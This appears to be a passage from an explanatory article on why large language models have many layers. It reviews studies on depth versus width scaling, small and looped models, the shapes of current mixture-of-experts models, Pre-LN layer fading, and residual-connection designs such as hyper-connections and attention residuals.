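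This is weaker evidence against composition than it may seem. A model that combines facts in pairs needs only about one more layer for four facts than for two. Such a small shift could easily go undetected in an average over the whole network, based on 20 examples per difficulty level.

Hu and colleagues found similar results. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the direction measure gave 44 layers for HellaSwag, 47 for GSM8K and 44 for competition maths. For a version trained to write long chains of thought, it gave 43, 43 and 47. That version's advantage in reasoning therefore probably comes from the extra tokens it writes, rather than from using more layers for each token.

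Curth and colleagues did find differences using a more controlled task, in which models read a chain of two to ten family relations and had to name the resulting relation in one token. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also did poorly on the task.

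The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 examples of the task. The models then used more of their layers to combine the relations and solved longer chains in later layers. But they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Making small adjustments to only the attention weights preserved both their language ability and their performance on these longer chains. The need to predict all kinds of text may therefore limit how many layers a model can devote to one kind of reasoning.

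### Small models trained from scratch

Pruning can't show how well a shallow model would perform if it had been shallow throughout training. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, tested this with simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained models with 1 to 12 layers and had GPT-4 grade the results out of 10. With an embedding dimension of 768, the scores were:

| Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
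|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 2 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| 4 | 8.43 | 9.01 | 8.44 |
| 8 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 8.36 |
| 12 | 8.30 | 9.20 | 8.23 |

A one-layer model could write fairly fluent stories, but it often lost track of the context. In one test, a girl introduces herself as Jane and asks Alice and Jack for their names. The model made Jack reply, "I'm Jane."

A model with two layers of 256 dimensions scored 7.23 for following instructions, while a model with one layer of 1,024 dimensions scored 6.09, despite having about eight times as many weights. The improvement from one layer to two was therefore not just an effect of size. This fits the theory that some lookups need two rounds of attention, although Eldan and Li didn't test that explanation. The scores improved little beyond four layers, but the stories use a small child's vocabulary and require far less knowledge than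 ordinary text.

### Two layers, used hundreds of times

A model with few layers can perform a deep computation by reusing them, as looped transformers do in theory. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built a two-layer network for puzzles, with 5 to 19 million parameters depending on the version. The network receives the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working vectors. In each cycle, it updates the working vectors six times and then the answer once. Three cycles make a round, which is equivalent to 42 layers, and the model runs 16 rounds, for a total of 672 layers.

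On very hard Sudoku puzzles, the model reached 87.4% accuracy after training on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled versions of them. This version used an MLP instead of attention to mix information between positions. The version with attention reached 74.7%, and a 27-million-parameter model that answered directly did not solve any. On large mazes, though, the attention version reached 85.3% and the MLP version 0%.

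Repeating the layers helped more than adding new ones. Increasing the depth of each Sudoku round from 20 layers to 42 raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.4%, but increasing it to 84 gave no further gain. A network with four different layers and a similar total depth reached only 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects the larger network overfitted the small training set, so the result may not hold when data are plentiful.

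The attention version also scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, which was more than several much larger language models scored at the time. A system built on the language model Grok 4 scored 79.6% in the same comparison. The small network had to be trained for each type of puzzle, and it can't generate text.

Repeating layers doesn't automatically help a language model. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) tested two models that run the same layers repeatedly and found that the separate passes contributed almost nothing. Both models had much less training than is now usual, so they may not yet have learned to use the extra passes.

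## Why are large language models built so deep?

Large language models are deep mainly because they are large. In experiments with the standard design, the best models have roughly 60 to 130 embedding dimensions per layer, so a model with thousands of dimensions has dozens of layers. Most single tasks need far fewer layers. The extra layers may lower the loss mostly by averaging out one another's errors rather than by carrying out longer chains of steps.

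### The shapes of current models

Recent open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have 43 to 93 layers. The figures below come from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Kimi's model card for K3, and, for the older K2.6, ThakiCloud's third-party analysis *Kimi K2.6*.

| Model | Layers (L) | Embedding dimension (d) | d / L | Hidden units per expert | Experts used per token | Total parameters |
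|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | 95 | 2,048 | 7 of 257 | 284 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 3,072 | 7 of 385 | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 2,048 | 9 of 385 | 1 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 77 | 3,072 | 18 of 898 | 2.8 trillion |

Nearly every layer in these models has hundreds of small MLPs, called experts, in place of a single large one, and sends each token through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the seven experts that process a token in a layer have 21,504 hidden units in total, which is three times d and close to the traditional 4d. All 385 experts in a layer have about 1.2 million hidden units in total, which gives the model much more room to store facts.

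The ratio of width to depth has changed little since GPT-3, which has 128 embedding dimensions for each layer of depth. Kimi K3 is relatively deep, with 50% more layers than K2.6 and the same embedding dimension.

### How many weights a layer adds

With m = 4d, the earlier count of 4d² + 2dm weights per layer comes to 12d², so the whole stack has about

12 · L · d²

weights. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and d = 12,288, this gives 174 billion, almost exactly its actual 175 billion. Doubling the number of layers costs as many weights as multiplying d by √2, or about 1.4.

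The formula doesn't work for models with experts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it gives 38 billion parameters, somewhat fewer than the 49 billion the model uses for each token and far fewer than its total. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 weights, so 385 experts in each of 61 layers have about 1.55 trillion weights. Developers can add parameters by adding experts, without changing L or d, so the wish for more parameters doesn't by itself explain the depth of these models.

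### How loss depends on depth and width

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of depth and width on next-token prediction loss. They used 203 training runs of the Chinchilla models, a family built in 2022 to study scaling, and fitted the formula

loss = A/dᵃ + B/Lᵇ + C/Tᶜ + E

where T is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average. Loss thus has a part that falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so doubling the number of layers halves that part and leaves the others unchanged.

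The depth exponent is the least certain. The larger Chinchilla models were both wider and deeper, with L growing roughly like d^0.67, so the effects of width and depth are hard to separate. Because the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing L with L − 2, and the exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2.

If both exponents are exactly 1, the best shape for a fixed number of weights follows from simple calculus. We minimise A/d + B/L while keeping L · d² constant, which gives

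d / L = A / (2B)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size. A model with eight times as many weights should have twice the embedding dimension and twice the layers, which halves both loss terms. The loss from limited model size should then be proportional to the number of weights to the power −1/3, close to the exponent of −0.34 measured for the Chinchilla models.

The formula also predicts how much a poor shape costs. At the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term. Moving away from it, with the number of weights fixed, has these effects:

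| Layers, relative to the best number | Embedding dimension | Increase in the width and depth terms together |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 2 times | 67% |
| half | 1.41 times | 14% |
| double | 0.71 times | 11% |
| four times | 0.5 times | 42% |

These percentages apply to only part of the loss, so the change in total loss is smaller. A model with twice or half the ideal number of layers is only slightly worse, so developers can choose a shape for other reasons.

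*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) calculates the optimal ratio and finds that four model families, including Chinchilla and GPT-3, lie close to it. But developers often copy each other's model shapes, so this agreement is weaker evidence for that ratio than results from training models with many different shapes would be.

### Averaging or composition?

Liu and colleagues compared three explanations of what additional layers do:

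- **Composition:** each layer builds on earlier results, and deeper networks add steps that shallower ones lack.
- **Smooth refinement:** layers take small steps along a smooth path, and more layers follow the path more precisely.
- **Averaging:** many layers make similar corrections with different errors, which partly cancel.

Averaging predicts the observed scaling, in which the loss falls like 1/L. The average of L independent errors is about 1/√L as large as a single error, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error. Smooth refinement predicts a faster fall, like 1/L³, because each step has an error of about 1/L², and L independent errors of this size add up to about 1/L^1.5. Composition doesn't predict any particular rate, because the benefit of another layer depends on the structure of the data.

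The way vectors changed inside the models also looked more like averaging. In Pythia-410m, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar small angles in all the middle layers. The few tokens that stopped changing early were mostly the first tokens of documents, not the simple tokens that should have stopped early if layers formed a hierarchy of increasingly abstract steps. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the depth L. Successive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path.

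Liu and colleagues then trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When its layers all had the same weights, so that its vectors followed a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 after enough training. When each layer had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1 and the updates resembled those in language models. But the small networks had no attention, and a random network has no useful intermediate steps for them to learn. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

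They also think a weaker kind of composition is possible, in which groups of similar layers carry out different steps. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers in Pythia-12b retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group used it to produce "Seattle". Adding layers could then enlarge each group and improve its average without adding steps.

Average loss could easily fail to show gains on a few tasks that need great depth. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a long chain of steps, and more layers raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 37%. The loss on that token falls by 2, but the average loss falls by only 0.002, well below the typical error of the fitted formula. Because one model has to handle all tasks, developers may need enough layers for the tasks that require the most depth, even if most text needs fewer.

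In theory, depth can be valuable because some structured functions, such as tracking five shuffled cups, need far less width when computed over many layers. But such functions are rare in ordinary text, and models can also write out their steps instead of using more layers. The theory therefore doesn't explain why 61 or 93 layers should be the right number.

### Does shape matter at a fixed size?

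According to *DepthBench*, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that width and depth had little effect on loss once they controlled for model size. Fahim and Karim (2026) disagree in *The Depth Delusion*, arguing that the best depth grows with computing power C only as C^0.12, while the best width grows as C^0.34. They also propose a critical depth of about 2.43 · log d, beyond which adding layers makes a model worse. By this rule, GPT-3 should have 23 layers instead of 96.

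They trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The losses of some of the larger ones were:

| Parameters | Shallowest model | Best model | Deepest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 layers: 2.847 | 24 layers: 2.821 | 80 layers: 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 layers: 2.553 | 40 layers: 2.519 | 72 layers: 2.681 |
| 7 billion | nothing below 32 layers | 32 layers: 2.298 | 64 layers: 2.417 |

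Very deep and narrow models clearly did worse. The two 7-billion-parameter models differed by 0.12, which means the deeper one gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. Over a moderate range, though, shape mattered as little as Kaplan and colleagues had found. The 1-billion-parameter models with 12, 24 and 48 layers differed by less than 0.03.

The experiments don't support the proposed exponents. Fahim and Karim derived them using coefficients from Kaplan and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own models, and the derivation contains a mistake. It assumes no penalty for depth, but then the loss depends on L and d only through L · d², so every way of dividing the weights between them gives the same loss. With the coefficients they give, their final formula also yields 0.28 for both exponents, not 0.12 and 0.34.

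The critical depth rule also fits poorly, since it allows 19 layers for the best 3-billion-parameter model, which has 40. The best models at the three sizes had 75, 61 and 128 dimensions per layer, which is compatible with a constant ratio of width to depth like the one Liu and colleagues predict. Small differences between the models mean little, because all of them used the same peak learning rate and random seed, and there were only two at the largest size.

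*DepthBench* tuned the learning rate for each design and still found that standard models with 400 million parameters got slightly worse with depth, with loss rising from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. Both studies suggest that the standard design gains nothing from being deeper and narrower than usual, at least up to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses seven times that many parameters for each token, and nobody has published a comparable test of shape at that size.

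### Why late layers can fade

Part of the problem is pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN), which most language models use. The model rescales a copy of the vector x to a standard length before each attention or MLP step F, and then adds the result to the original vector:

new x = x + F(LN(x))

Because F always receives an input of standard length, its output tends to stay about the same size while the sum x keeps growing, so later updates change the direction of x less and less. F also becomes less sensitive to changes in x, because once x is ten times as long, rescaling makes a given change in it ten times smaller. A late layer therefore passes on its input almost unchanged.

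The original transformer normalised the vector after each addition, which prevents this growth but can make gradients unstable in deep networks. Pre-LN solved that problem and made deep models much easier to train, but it doesn't ensure that every layer is useful.

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in models of fixed width. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. A 16-layer model had 13 effective layers, while a 32-layer model had only 18. The threshold is strict, so the other 14 layers may still have helped a little.

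Deeper models were better overall. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (so lower is better), fell with each increase in depth, from 13.72 with 12 layers to 13.47 with 32. This contradicts Fahim and Karim's rule, which allows only 20 layers even for d = 4,096. Fahim and Karim also think the earliest layers learn too little because the gradient shrinks before it reaches them, whereas Muhtar and colleagues find that the late layers are the weak ones.

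Muhtar and colleagues show that several common techniques slow the growth of the residual sum, including weight decay (which pushes weights towards zero during training), longer training sequences, and mixture-of-experts layers. At first, increasing the depth of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 16 to 32 layers lowered average accuracy on two tests by 0.5 points. After they combined these techniques with attention heads that share keys and values, the 32-layer model reached 44.1%, more than 4 points above the original 16-layer model, and the share of effective layers rose from 53% to 75%.

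The techniques also improved models whose depth didn't change, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better use of depth. Slower growth alone doesn't guarantee a better model, since very strong weight decay kept the sum small but raised perplexity to 773.

### Designs that benefit from more layers

Changing how layers pass on their results has worked better than changing the normalisation. Hyper-connections replace the single residual sum with several parallel ones, usually four, and learn how to mix them. Attention residuals give each layer a weighted average of the token embedding and all earlier outputs, so a late layer can retrieve an early result directly. At 400 million parameters, *DepthBench* reports these losses:

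| Design | 16 layers, d = 1,216 | 32 layers, d = 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |

Models with attention residuals or hyper-connections kept improving with depth up to 70 layers, even with only 640 dimensions, or about 9 per layer. Their late layers also depended more on each other than those in standard Pre-LN models. Skipping one layer strongly changed a later layer's update in about 16% of cases with attention residuals and 7% with hyper-connections, but only 1% with standard Pre-LN.

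The advantage of depth was especially clear on science and maths, where deeper models with either design gave higher probability to the correct answers. Standard models showed a weak or inconsistent trend. This fits the idea that a few kinds of text benefit from more steps. However, the test measured only the probability of given answers, not whether the models could produce them.

At 1.6 billion parameters, models with attention residuals still improved with depth, as did the design in *Depth Memory* (2026), but models with hyper-connections no longer clearly did. The *Depth Memory* design had the lowest perplexity at every shape tested.

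Large models use modified versions of these designs, and the evidence for those versions is weaker. DeepSeek-V4 restricts how hyper-connections mix their streams to keep training stable. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes, and its layers retrieve block summaries instead of every earlier output. In the tests of models with 400 million parameters, the restricted hyper-connections worked best with 24 layers, and the block version of attention residuals worked best with 20.

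The block version gave almost no weight to the output of the first eight layers in a 32-layer model, so it wasted a quarter of its depth. The restricted hyper-connections made the four streams nearly identical. Both versions still had lower losses than standard Pre-LN. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) also reports better results on every task tested with a 48-billion-parameter model. The new connections may therefore be worth using even if they don't justify 93 layers.

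Deep and narrow shapes have another advantage in small models. The embedding table and the output matrix together have 2Vd weights, so a smaller d leaves more weights for the layers. With 400 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000, these two matrices have 122 million weights at d = 1,216 but only 64 million at d = 640. *DepthBench* cites MobileLLM, a 2024 project, as evidence that deep and narrow models perform well at sizes under a billion parameters. The tests in *DepthBench* show that the extra weights in the layers can't be the whole explanation, because models with hyper-connections or attention residuals still benefited from depth when every model had 300 million weights in its layers.

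### The cost of running more layers

Two models with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation and memory to run. If L · d² stays constant, L · d grows in proportion to √L, and so do the memory for stored keys and values and the computation for comparing positions. Going from 16 layers to 70 at 400 million parameters raised the computation for a 4,096-token text by nearly half and more than doubled the memory for keys and values. Running time increased even more, because layers have to run one after another and narrow layers use the hardware less efficiently.

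Fahim and Karim suggest that developers prefer depth partly because placing successive layers on different chips is simpler than splitting one wide layer across many. They also suggest that the success of very deep image-recognition networks in the 2010s may have made depth the default choice. They offer no measurements for either explanation, but since moderate changes in shape hardly affect the loss, even small practical advantages could determine how many layers a model has.
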